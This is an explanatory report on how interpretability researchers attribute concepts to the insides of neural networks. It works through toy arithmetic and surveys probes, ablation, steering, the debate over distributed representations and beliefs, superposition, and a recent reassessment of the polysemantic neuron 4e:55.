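# Which concepts can be attributed to the inside of a neural network: the evidence from features and circuits

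## What does it mean to say that a network represents a concept?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through a series of processing stages called layers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines the rules each layer follows by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs are good enough. Anyone with a copy of the finished network can inspect every number in it and still understand little about how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain networks by studying their internal workings. Its researchers often report that some neuron or pattern stands for something familiar, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, Tuesday or the falsehood of a statement. Such a claim is a concept-level attribution, which assigns a concept that people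 can name to an internal part or pattern of a network.

### Activations, neurons and directions

For any input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activation. A transformer, the design behind current language models, also has a running list for each word, and every layer adds its output to that list. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes this running list, the residual stream, as the central object of the transformer.

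Suppose the stream holds three numbers (thousands in real models) and is (1, 2, 0) when the word "dog" reaches a layer with two neurons. Each neuron multiplies the three numbers by its own weights, adds the results and applies a nonlinearity, which here replaces negative totals with zero. The first neuron has weights (1, 1, 0), so its total is 3 and it outputs 3. The second has weights (1, −1, 0), so its total is −1 and it outputs 0. The layer's activation is therefore (3, 0), with one coordinate for each neuron. If the layer adds the first neuron's output only to the third number in the stream, the stream becomes (1, 2, 3).

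A direction is a fixed weighted combination of coordinates. If the residual stream is (1, 2, 3) on "dog", the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) gives 0.6 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.0. If the stream is (2, −1, −1) on "piano", the same direction gives 0.4. A researcher who sees high values on dogs and low ones elsewhere may well call it the "dog" direction. A single neuron is a direction with one weight of 1 and the rest 0. Gurnee and colleagues suggest looking at neurons first because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, which makes single neurons more likely to be meaningful on their own. This reason does not apply to the coordinates of the residual stream, because no nonlinearity acts on them separately.

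### Local and distributed codes

In a local code, each concept has its own unit. Three units could encode a dog as (1, 0, 0), a cat as (0, 1, 0) and a horse as (0, 0, 1). A distributed code spreads each concept over several units, so a dog could be (1, 1, 0), a cat (0, 1, 1) and a horse (1, 0, 1). Each unit now responds to two animals, and no single unit picks out dogs. But adding the first two units and subtracting the third gives 2 for the dog and 0 for the other two, so the direction (1, 1, −1) recovers the concept.

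Gurnee and colleagues borrow a scale from neuroscience for how many neurons take part in representing a concept. One end has individual cells that respond to a particular concept, such as the much-cited one that responds to pictures of Jennifer Aniston. At the other end, a whole brain region takes part in representing anything at all. Sparse codes, in which a small subset of neurons represents a concept, fall in between, and Gurnee and colleagues place superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions, among them.

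### The pattern and what it is about

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. In the toy case, the vehicle is the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the content, if the researcher is right, is dogs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends this distinction because it separates the question of which contents a network represents from the question of which internal patterns carry them.

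Content is the harder of the two to determine. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) revives a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in the 1980s. Suppose that a horse in poor light triggers the same internal state as a dog. Why does the state represent "dog", applied mistakenly, rather than "dog, or horse in poor light", applied correctly? Correlation cannot settle this, because the state correlates, if anything, better with the second option. Landau and Keren look for the answer in the state's function, including what the rest of the system does with it.

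The word "feature" blurs the same distinction, and the literature uses it in at least four ways. Gurnee and colleagues mean a property of the input that most people would recognise, which is a content. Williams and colleagues point out that other researchers mean an internal component, such as a neuron or a direction, which is a vehicle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reserve the word for the variables of the network's computation, which researchers have to posit and then discover, as physicists did with subatomic particles. The fourth use comes from work with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break activations down into a long dictionary of candidate directions. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, follows common practice in calling the dictionary's entries features.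 From here on, "feature" means a unit of representation that the network is presumed to use, which is close to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense. An entry in an autoencoder's dictionary is called a "latent", and whether a latent matches a feature is an open question in each case.

### Harding's three criteria

Machine-learning papers often call any intermediate activation a representation, a standard too easily met to be worth testing. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three criteria for a more demanding sense. She divides the network at some layer into an upstream part, which turns an input into an activation, and a downstream part, which turns that activation into an output.

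The criterion of information requires that the activations carry information about the property in question. Harding measures it as the mutual information between the property Z and the activation h:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activation, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the sentences in a collection mention a dog, H(Z) is one bit. A classifier trained to predict from the activation whether a sentence mentions a dog cannot have an expected loss on such sentences below H(Z | h), so a loss of 0.2 bits guarantees that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about dogs. This information is a property of the pattern across many inputs, so a single activation taken alone carries none.

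The use criterion requires that the network draw on the information about Z to perform its task. To test this, one reduces the information about Z in the activation, leaves all other information intact, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. In Harding's example, a model has to continue "the man with the children" with a verb. Suppose it gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about grammatical number (singular or plural) moves both to 50%, the model was using that information. A shift to 99% "was" and 1% "were" might also count as worse performance, but it would not be evidence that the model used information about number.

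The misrepresentation criterion requires that the pattern can be wrong, meaning that it can occur when the concept is absent and lead to a corresponding error in behaviour. Harding imagines that BERT, an older language model, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suggests this is because the model internally misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, changing only the activation so that it indicates a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

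*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats the third criterion as redundant for its own purposes. Yetman drops it because accuracy and success do not always go together. A driver who systematically misuses a good map will reliably fail, while a map that is wrong about everything except the highways will serve a driver who stays on them. These examples are a reason not to explain every failure by a false representation. The test is still useful, because a pattern that occurs wrongly and changes behaviour accordingly is the best available evidence on Fodor's question of whether the content is "dog" or the disjunction. Harding in any case offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition.

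Yetman's other objection matters more in practice. Harding ties each attribution to one task, but Yetman thinks a representation should be useful across tasks, just as a map of Toronto should help from any starting point in the city. A researcher who has shown that a network uses a candidate representation on one task has shown this only for that task.

### Probes, ablation, patching and steering

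A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations with known labels ("dog", "no dog") and then test on new ones. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple function can extract. Failure is only weak evidence that the information is missing, since the researcher may have probed for the wrong thing. Li and colleagues trained a network on move lists from the board game Othello and then probed it for whether each square was black, white or empty, and only nonlinear probes worked. When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was enough, as Yetman recounts.

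Ablation removes a neuron, latent or direction to see what changes in the output. To delete the toy "dog" direction from (1, 2, 3), we subtract 3.0 × (0.6, 0, 0.8), which leaves (−0.8, 2, 0.6), a vector whose dot product with the direction is zero. If the network then does worse with dogs in particular, the ablation removed something that contributed to how it handles them. If nothing changes, the direction may still have played a part, because another component can produce the same result. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down from a grease fire and a lightning strike at once. A drop in performance can also mislead, because ablation can damage other information carried by the same activations. Harding describes a case in which removing information about grammatical number also scrambles information about sentence structure.

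In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies an activation from one run into the other. For example, the researcher might replace (2, −1, −1) in the "piano" run with (1, 2, 3) from the "dog" run and check whether the output is now about dogs. If it is, the difference between the two activations at that point is enough to change the output. But patching copies every difference between the two activations, including any unrelated to dogs, so the method's precision depends on the choice of inputs.

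Steering adds a direction to an activation to change behaviour. Adding 5 times the "dog" direction, (0.6, 0, 0.8), to the "piano" activation yields (5, −1, 3), which now reads 5.4 along the "dog" direction. When researchers at Anthropic forced a "Golden Gate Bridge" latent in their model Claude 3 Sonnet to a very high value, the model brought up the bridge where it otherwise would not have, and even identified itself as the bridge. Yetman thinks that such latents appear to meet all the conditions for representation. That seems too generous if steering is the only evidence, because steering shows that a direction can change behaviour but not whether the network relies on it at ordinary values. The Othello work provides stronger evidence. Nanda and colleagues added a vector that flipped one square from "yours" to "mine", and the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. An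 effect that specific is hard to explain by the size of the intervention alone, though interventions can also mislead in subtler ways.

### Why a successful probe does not prove use

Probes take little compute and often reach high accuracy, which makes them the easiest of these methods to over-interpret. Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed how this can happen in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, a language model, to predict parts of speech, using 45 grammatical tags. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which they gave each distinct word one of the 45 tags at random. A word kept its tag wherever it occurred, so "dog" might count as a preposition throughout.

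| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. On the random one, the large probe reaches 92.8%, which it can only do by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Most of its success with real grammar might also come from memorisation. The companion post, the Stanford NLP Group's *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, points out that nobody says a camera has learned to classify images because someone can train a classifier on its photographs. It also reports that a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.1% on a random baseline representation and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, so judging by accuracy alone, ELMo's training would seem to have achieved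 nothing.

The random tags also show that a probe can accurately predict something the network does not use. Hewitt and Liang made up the tags after ELMo had been trained, so ELMo cannot have had any use for them, yet probes could still predict them. A large gap between accuracy on the real task and the random one is not evidence of use either, because it only makes it less likely that the probe memorised the answers. Evidence of use requires intervening on the network. The gap also depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a model with random weights and found that accuracy dropped substantially. Control tasks are still a sensible precaution, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the same method.

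### Five tests for a "dog" direction

This report adds two practical criteria to Harding's three so that attributions can be compared. A unit is selective if it responds to the concept and to little else. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for the gap in the table above, which describes a probe, not a unit of the network.) A unit is reproducible if a second analysis finds it again.

In an invented example, a researcher runs all five tests on the earlier direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). The direction passes the test for information, because a probe that uses only the value along it sorts new sentences into "dog" and "no dog" with 94% accuracy, on a balanced set where guessing would give 50%.

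To test selectivity, she takes 10,000 ordinary sentences, 500 of which mention a dog. The value exceeds 2.0 on 450 of those and on 150 others. Recall, the share of dog sentences that score above 2.0, is 90%. Precision, the share of sentences scoring above 2.0 that mention a dog, is 75%. Gurnee and colleagues interpret high recall with low precision as a sign that the unit either mixes unrelated things or represents something broader than the label. Here 120 of the 150 other sentences are about wolves and foxes, so "canine" is a better label. She would have missed this if she had compared dogs only with pianos, so the negative examples need to include closely related concepts.

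To test whether the network uses the direction, she ablates it while the network continues "The dog began to". The probability of "bark" falls from 40% to 5%, while sentences about pianos come out as before. If the ablation had damaged every sentence equally, she would have learned that the direction matters to the network, but not that it has anything to do with dogs.

To show misrepresentation, the researcher needs a case where the network makes a mistake. She finds one in a story about a horse called Rex, where the value is 2.8 and the network has the horse bark. When she lowers the value to what horses normally produce, the network has Rex neigh. That supports the content "canine" over "canine, or horse with a dog's name". If Rex had neighed from the start despite the high value, the rest of the network would evidently not be using the direction as a sign of dogs, and the direction might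 only register pet names. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the reverse test, which is to patch the information into an input that lacks it and see whether the network makes the corresponding mistake.

An attribution that looks good can still fail to reproduce. A second analysis with a different random starting point might return (0.58, 0.05, 0.81), which is practically the same direction, or it might return two directions, one for pets and one for wild canines. Williams and colleagues would not call the second outcome an error, since they doubt that a network has one true division into parts, any more than an animal has to be either organs or cells. Even if they are right, the researcher could then say only that the network carries and uses information about canines, not that the original direction is the unit in which it does so.

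## Does spreading a concept over many units rule out discrete concepts and beliefs?

Philosophers argued about distributed codes long before researchers looked for concepts inside language models. In the 1980s connectionism, the attempt to model the mind with networks of simple units, became a rival to models built from symbols. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if human memory works like certain networks, people have no beliefs. Eliminativism is the view that some familiar category of things, such as witches or beliefs, does not exist. Ramsey and colleagues took no position on whether human memory does work that way. But if their reasoning is sound, it also counts against finding a belief inside an artificial network that stores information in the same way.

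### What common sense expects of a belief

Folk psychology is the everyday theory that explains what people do by what they believe and want. Ramsey and colleagues think it commits us to "propositional modularity", the view that beliefs have content, cause behaviour and other beliefs, and are separate from one another. So someone can, for example, wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

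In their other example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he infers that the butler is lying. Either belief would have been enough for that inference, but common sense assumes that there is a fact about whether he relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

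Older models of memory fit this picture. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node, linked to the concepts the proposition contains, so deleting the node removes that memory and leaves the others intact.

### Sixteen propositions in 73 numbers

Ramsey and colleagues built a network, Network A, that does not fit the view that beliefs are discrete. It has 16 input units, 4 hidden units between input and output, and 1 output unit. The input for each proposition is sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. They trained the network on ten true propositions and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills", until its output was above 0.9 for all the true ones and below 0.1 for all the false ones. The trained network also correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither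 was in the training set.

A network of this size has 68 weights and 5 biases, constants that the hidden and output units add to their totals. Every answer depends on many of these 73 numbers, and each number affects many answers. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one proposition contributed to a given answer. They then trained Network B on the same list plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no group of differences corresponded to the extra proposition.

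This comparison lacks a control. Training usually starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same sixteen propositions would probably also differ throughout. Unless two such networks are compared, the differences provide little evidence of where the seventeenth proposition is stored. Ramsey and colleagues also did not report trying to delete a single proposition from Network A by adjusting its weights.

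The argument comes down to four premises:

1. Common sense requires beliefs to be discrete states with content, each of which can be active on one occasion and idle on another.
2. Networks like A contain no discrete state that represents a single proposition.
3. Only a discrete state of the network could play the causal role of a single belief.
4. If the best theory of memory contains nothing that resembles beliefs as common sense describes them, beliefs do not exist.

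It follows that if the best psychological theory of human memory is a network like A, there are no beliefs. The theory has to be psychological because if the network only implemented a symbolic memory, the discrete states could be in that memory.

Stich soon gave up premise 4. A theory can be badly wrong about things that exist, as Ptolemy's was about the planets. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich came to think that no correct theory of reference settles how bad the errors must be before a word refers to nothing, and that eliminativism is therefore probably neither true nor false. This is a problem for eliminativists, but whether a network has separable parts with content still depends on premises 2 and 3.

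### Coffee in a cup and coffee in a tin

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky used coffee to show that even a single concept may not have a fixed pattern. Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee leaves a pattern that represents coffee as it is in a cup, a hot brown liquid touching porcelain. The same subtraction with a tin of coffee leaves a pattern that represents granules.

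A simplified version uses four units, which stand for "upright container", "brown liquid", "brown granules" and "burnt smell". A cup of coffee is (1, 1, 0, 1) and an empty cup is (1, 0, 0, 0), so the difference is (0, 1, 0, 1). A tin of coffee is (1, 0, 1, 1) and an empty tin is (1, 0, 0, 0), so the difference is (0, 0, 1, 1). The two "coffee" patterns share only the burnt smell, which burnt toast also has. Smolensky concluded that coffee corresponds to a family of similar patterns, and that it is only approximately right to speak of a "coffee" part that recurs across contexts.

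Even so, a probe can detect coffee in these patterns using a single direction. Adding the last three numbers gives 2 for the full cup and the full tin, and 0 for the empty ones. Adding coffee to a pattern is harder, because the cup needs the vector (0, 1, 0, 1) and the tin needs (0, 0, 1, 1). A probe could therefore detect coffee in every context even though no single vector would add it in all of them.

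### Parts without units of their own

Fodor and Pylyshyn raised a different objection in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They held that mental representations must have combinatorial structure, as sentences do, and that connectionist theories are not committed to any such structure. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* illustrates the point with "Mary loves John", whose content depends on the content of "loves" and on who fills which position. Anyone who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, describes the challenge to connectionists as explaining such regularities without postulating sentence-like mental symbols. Adding up the patterns for individual words is not enough, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same sum.

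Smolensky's solution in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* uses a vector *f* for each word (the filler) and a vector *r* for each position (the role). For each pair of a word and its position, it multiplies every number in *f* by every number in *r*, which gives the tensor product *f* ⊗ *r*. Each unit holds one of these products, added up over all the pairs, so the full representation is the sum of *f* ⊗ *r* over all pairs.

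Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1). We leave out the verb, which would need its own role.

- Cats as subject: (1, 1, 2, 2)
- Dogs as object: (3, −3, 1, −1)
- Cats chase dogs: (4, −2, 3, 1)
- Dogs chase cats: (4, 2, 3, −1)

The two sentences now differ. To find the subject of the first, we multiply each pair of numbers by the subject role vector, add the products, and divide by 2, the vector's squared length. This gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which are the numbers for "cats". The object role gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, the numbers for "dogs". Recovery is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

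Now suppose that foxes, (0, 5), do the chasing instead of cats. We add the difference between "foxes" and "cats", bound to the subject role, which is (−1, −1, 3, 3), and get (3, −3, 6, 4). All four units have changed, but the object we recover is still (3, 1). We can replace the subject without changing the object, even though no unit is reserved for the subject. So premise 2 does not follow from the fact that every unit helps represent every part of the sentence. Network A might still lack such an arrangement, but we would have to examine it to find out.

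Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, argued that this still did not solve the problem. The standard objection from his side was about causes. A process can act on the word "cats" in a written sentence because the word is there on the page, whereas (4, −2, 3, 1) contains only four activation values, from which someone has to calculate "cats". Answering this objection requires experiments that intervene on the calculated part.

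McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, ran such experiments in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026). They trained a second model, whose vectors are tensor products by construction (followed by a linear transformation), to imitate the vectors inside a target network. When they fed these imitations to the rest of the target network, its behaviour changed little or not at all. This held both for small networks trained on tasks such as reversing lists of letters and for seven large language models. When they edited the vectors for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object, the network behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

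The method also worked for sentences with "scientist" as the subject when its training had included the word only in other positions. That would be hard to explain if each combination of word and position had its own unrelated vector. The good fit alone is weaker evidence than the edits, since other ways of binding words to positions might fit as well. The edits count against the objection about causes, at least for the structures that McCoy and colleagues tested.

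### Which belief did the work?

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, rejects premise 3. The gene for sickle-cell anaemia has a distinct role in genetics, although the chemical structures that make it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Beliefs could likewise be discrete in psychology without being discrete in the theory of the underlying network. Egan also cites a small distributed network by Forster and Saidel in which a single representation can come and go, which also counts against premise 2.

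Egan's reply protects common sense because it allows a person or a network to have a belief even if nobody can point to the part that carries it. For the same reason, it doesn't help a researcher who wants to find that part and change it.

Other critics, including Gary Cottrell and Adrian Cussins, proposed that a belief is a pattern over the hidden units. For "Dogs have fur", Network A produces (21, 75, 73, 12), a single point in a four-dimensional space. Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs last while patterns disappear when the input does, and that a network has at most one pattern at a time. The first point is a good reason not to identify patterns with long-standing beliefs, but it does not count against concepts, which can be active for a moment. As for the second, having one pattern at a time does not limit a network to one content, because a single pattern can carry several,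 as (4, −2, 3, 1) carries both cats and dogs.

The critics next proposed that a lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that in Network A the dispositions behind different patterns are inseparable, so one cannot be active while another is idle. But Egan points out that symbolic models also have to treat some beliefs as dispositions, because they do not have enough data structures to store everything a person believes.

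Andy Clark tried to explain how beliefs cause actions without treating beliefs as separate states. On his account, as Stich reports it, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who dials 999 after seeing a crash would not have dialled without believing there had been a crash, but would still have dialled without believing that cats have fur. Stich objected that this test fails for Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau drew his conclusion from his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered the hotel and drawn the same conclusion, so the test would wrongly imply that the train belief played no part.

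In an artificial network, researchers can repair the test if they can isolate the relevant directions. Suppose a researcher has found a "train" direction and a "hotel" direction in a model that reasons about the butler. In the original run, the "hotel" value was low. When she removes the "train" direction, the model still concludes that the butler is lying, because the "hotel" value rises. She then repeats the removal while holding the "hotel" value at its original level. If the conclusion disappears, the model relied on the "train" direction in the original run, and the "hotel" direction was only a backup.

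All of this depends on finding two directions that a researcher can change one at a time. Premise 2 concerns whether a network has such directions, so researchers can test it once they can isolate and change directions, and the answer may differ between networks and contents. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden discrete encoding would seriously undermine their argument, and left it to their critics to show that one was likely.

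### From concepts to beliefs

A separable "dog" direction is still not a belief about dogs. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which finds the concepts a system is using, from propositional interpretability, which finds its attitudes to whole propositions. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if we knew the full proposition, we would not know whether the system has it as a goal, treats it as a fact or supposes it for the sake of argument. A general direction for truth, if there is one, would help identify the attitude but not the proposition.

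Chalmers thinks a sparse autoencoder's dictionary cannot have a separate entry for every proposition, so concepts have to combine. He describes work by Feng and colleagues, who trained one probe for names, one for countries and a third to match names with countries. Together, the probes recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". This is a step towards reading propositions from activations, but so far it has been done only in small artificial worlds where the researchers know the possible facts beforehand.

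A model's lasting beliefs would have to be in its weights. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, suggest that a model can store a fact as a connection between features, such as one from "Michael Jordan" to "basketball player". Ramsey and colleagues had similarly allowed that, in networks where single units stand for things, a strong connection from one unit to another could represent that the second property accompanies the first. If directions can take the place of units, their own example of a network with locatable propositions extends to distributed networks. But Beckmann and Queloz also stress that such mechanisms exist alongside memorised text and shallow word associations. A model might therefore give the right answer about Jordan without using the stored fact.

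The nearest thing to Henry's lapse of memory is model editing, in which researchers change selected weights to alter one fact. Chalmers discusses the work of Meng and colleagues, who edited a middle layer of the language model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but given "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Such edits also seem to depend on particular words, with "cheese" and "fromage" handled quite separately. We would ordinarily expect someone who had changed their mind about where the tower is to give the new answer whether asked about the tower or about Rome, so the edit changed something narrower than a belief.

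## Can a single neuron stand for a concept?

The simplest way for a network to represent a concept would be with a single neuron. A neuron has a fixed position in a given model, so researchers can read its value, set it to zero or trace its connections without first training a probe or calculating a direction. If a neuron responded to dogs and little else, and the rest of the network used it as a sign of dogs, it would be a discrete part of the kind that Ramsey and colleagues could not find in Network A. Early work on image networks suggested that such neurons were common.

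### Matching neurons to labelled pictures

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled about 63,000 pictures with labels for nearly 1,200 concepts, including dogs, wheels, wood and the colour red. Many of the labels marked exactly which pixels belonged to the concept. A neuron in the networks they studied produces a separate value for each region of a picture, so they could check whether it fired in the places that the label covered. They kept the regions where a neuron's value was in its top 0.5% for the whole collection, and scored the overlap with each concept as intersection over union:

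IoU = (pixels in both) / (pixels in either)

A neuron counted as a detector if its best score was above 0.04, and it took the name of the concept with that score.

That threshold is low. Suppose a neuron's strongest regions cover 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 3,000, and 200 pixels lie in both. The union is 3,800 pixels and the IoU is 0.053, so the neuron counts as a dog detector even though 80% of the pixels where it fires lie outside any dog. One reason for a low threshold is that a neuron that responds only to dogs' noses would overlap very little with whole dogs. But a neuron that responds to both dogs and teapots also gets just one name, so the number of named neurons is a poor guide to how many have only one meaning.

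Bau and colleagues included a good control. With 1,200 labels, almost any unit might match one, so they randomly rotated a layer's activation, replacing each neuron with a weighted mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The rotated layer carries the same information, but its units matched far fewer concepts. Neurons in that network were therefore better places to look for concepts than arbitrary directions.

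### Cat faces and car fronts

A polysemantic neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated. The best-known example is 4e:55, neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues reported in *Zoom In* (2020) that it fired for cat faces and the fronts of cars. Its value carries information about cats, but it fails the test for selectivity because a high value may equally mean a car.

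Olah and colleagues also described a circuit that seemed to show how such mixtures form. InceptionV1 had a neuron for cars in one layer, and in the next layer the car signal spread over several neurons that mainly responded to dogs. It was odd for the network to mix cars with dogs when it already had a good car neuron. Olah and colleagues explained this as superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles.

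### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose a network has to record whether a picture contains a cat, a car or a piano, and has only two neurons to do it with. It can give each concept a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

- Cat: (1, 0)
- Car: (−1/2, √3/2)
- Piano: (−1/2, −√3/2)

In this example, the two neurons apply no nonlinearity, so their values can be negative. A concept's reading is the activation's value along that concept's direction.

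If the picture contains only a cat, the activation is (1, 0). The reading is 1 for the cat and −1/2 for both the car and the piano. A ReLU, the nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these readings into 1, 0 and 0, which match the picture exactly. The results are also exact for a picture with only a car or only a piano.

If the picture contains a cat and a car, the activation is the sum of their directions, (1/2, √3/2). The readout is 1/2 for the cat, −1/4 + 3/4 = 1/2 for the car, and −1/4 − 3/4 = −1 for the piano, which the ReLU sets to 0. So the network correctly registers no piano but registers the cat and the car at only half strength. If all three are in the picture, their directions cancel out and every readout is 0.

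Neither neuron stands for a single concept. The first takes the value 1 for a cat and −0.5 for a car or a piano. The second takes the value 0 for a cat, 0.87 for a car and −0.87 for a piano. A researcher who looked at one neuron at a time would find no clear concept in either, although the network can recover all three concepts as long as they rarely occur together.

That condition is what makes the arrangement cheap. The alternative is to give the cat and the car a neuron each and leave the piano out, which produces an error whenever there is a piano. If each concept appears independently with probability *p*, the average squared error is

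- 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³ with three overlapping directions
- *p* with the piano left out

When each concept appears in 1% of pictures, overlapping gives an error of about 0.00015 and dropping the piano gives about 0.01, which is some 66 times larger. When each appears in half of all pictures, overlapping gives 0.56 and dropping the piano gives 0.50, so dropping it is better. Most concepts that people can name are sparse, meaning that they appear rarely, because any given picture or sentence involves very few of them.

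Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, investigated whether training produces such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of feature values *x* into fewer hidden units and then rebuild it:

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Here *W* gives each feature its direction and *b* is a list of constants. One network had five features of decreasing importance and two hidden units. When every feature was always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had hidden units.

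Ordinary training can produce superposition, especially when features are sparse. But Elhage and colleagues chose the features themselves, made them unrelated to one another in the main experiments, and trained the networks only to copy their input. Their results make superposition a plausible explanation for neurons like 4e:55, but don't show whether it is the right one.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

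The AI Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which is an observation, from superposition, which is one possible cause of it. The post gives three other possible causes: features that are at right angles to one another but do not line up with the neurons, nonlinear codes, and compositional codes.

A numerical example shows the first of these. Suppose two neurons represent a cat as (0.6, 0.8) and a car as (0.8, −0.6), which are at right angles because 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The first neuron fires for both, at 0.6 and 0.8, so it looks as mixed as 4e:55. But the two neurons represent only two concepts, which do not interfere. When both are in the picture, the activation is (1.4, 0.2), and projecting it onto either concept's direction gives exactly 1. A nonlinear code can also make a neuron look mixed, for example if the neuron takes the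 value 1 for a cat and 2 for a car.

The remedy depends on the cause. When the features are at right angles, rotating the layer can give each one its own coordinate. Under superposition no rotation can do this, because there are more features than coordinates. Many researchers therefore stopped labelling neurons and began training sparse autoencoders, whose dictionaries can hold more directions than the layer has dimensions.

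There is also a more mundane possibility, which is that the neuron has one meaning and the researchers have failed to see it.

### A V-shaped explanation

On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay in which he retracts much of the case he had helped to make. He says that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that the famous examples of it were mistakes. He thinks neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape, which appears both in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle.

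The neuron also fires for V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, from the news aggregator Head Topics, lists the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train as other images that activate it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron stays inactive for a dobermann's face and a snail's shell.

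This is Fodor's problem again, here with a choice between "V shape" and "cat or car" as what the neuron represents. The pool table and the bullet train are evidence for "V shape", because a neuron that represented only "cat or car" would not be expected to fire for them. But a few well-chosen pictures don't show what share of V shapes the neuron responds to, or what share of its responses are to V shapes. According to Head Topics, Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he saw the pattern in about five seconds. People quickly find something in common in almost any set of pictures, so the label needs to be tested on new pictures that someone else has chosen.

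According to Head Topics, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. The revised claim is easier to defend because both descriptions can be true. A V shape makes the neuron fire, and later layers may still use its value as evidence for a cat or a car. A researcher who wants to know what happens when the neuron is removed also needs to know how later layers use it.

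Cammarata reports a different problem with the circuit that spread a car over dog neurons. In the two-neuron example, storing the piano is useful only because something later multiplies the activation by the piano's direction. He says that nothing in InceptionV1 does this with the combination of dog neurons, so storing the car there has no use. He and Olah never showed another circuit of this kind, and he knows of no other in print. If he is right, the pattern fails the test for use, and the case for superposition in InceptionV1 loses its main example.

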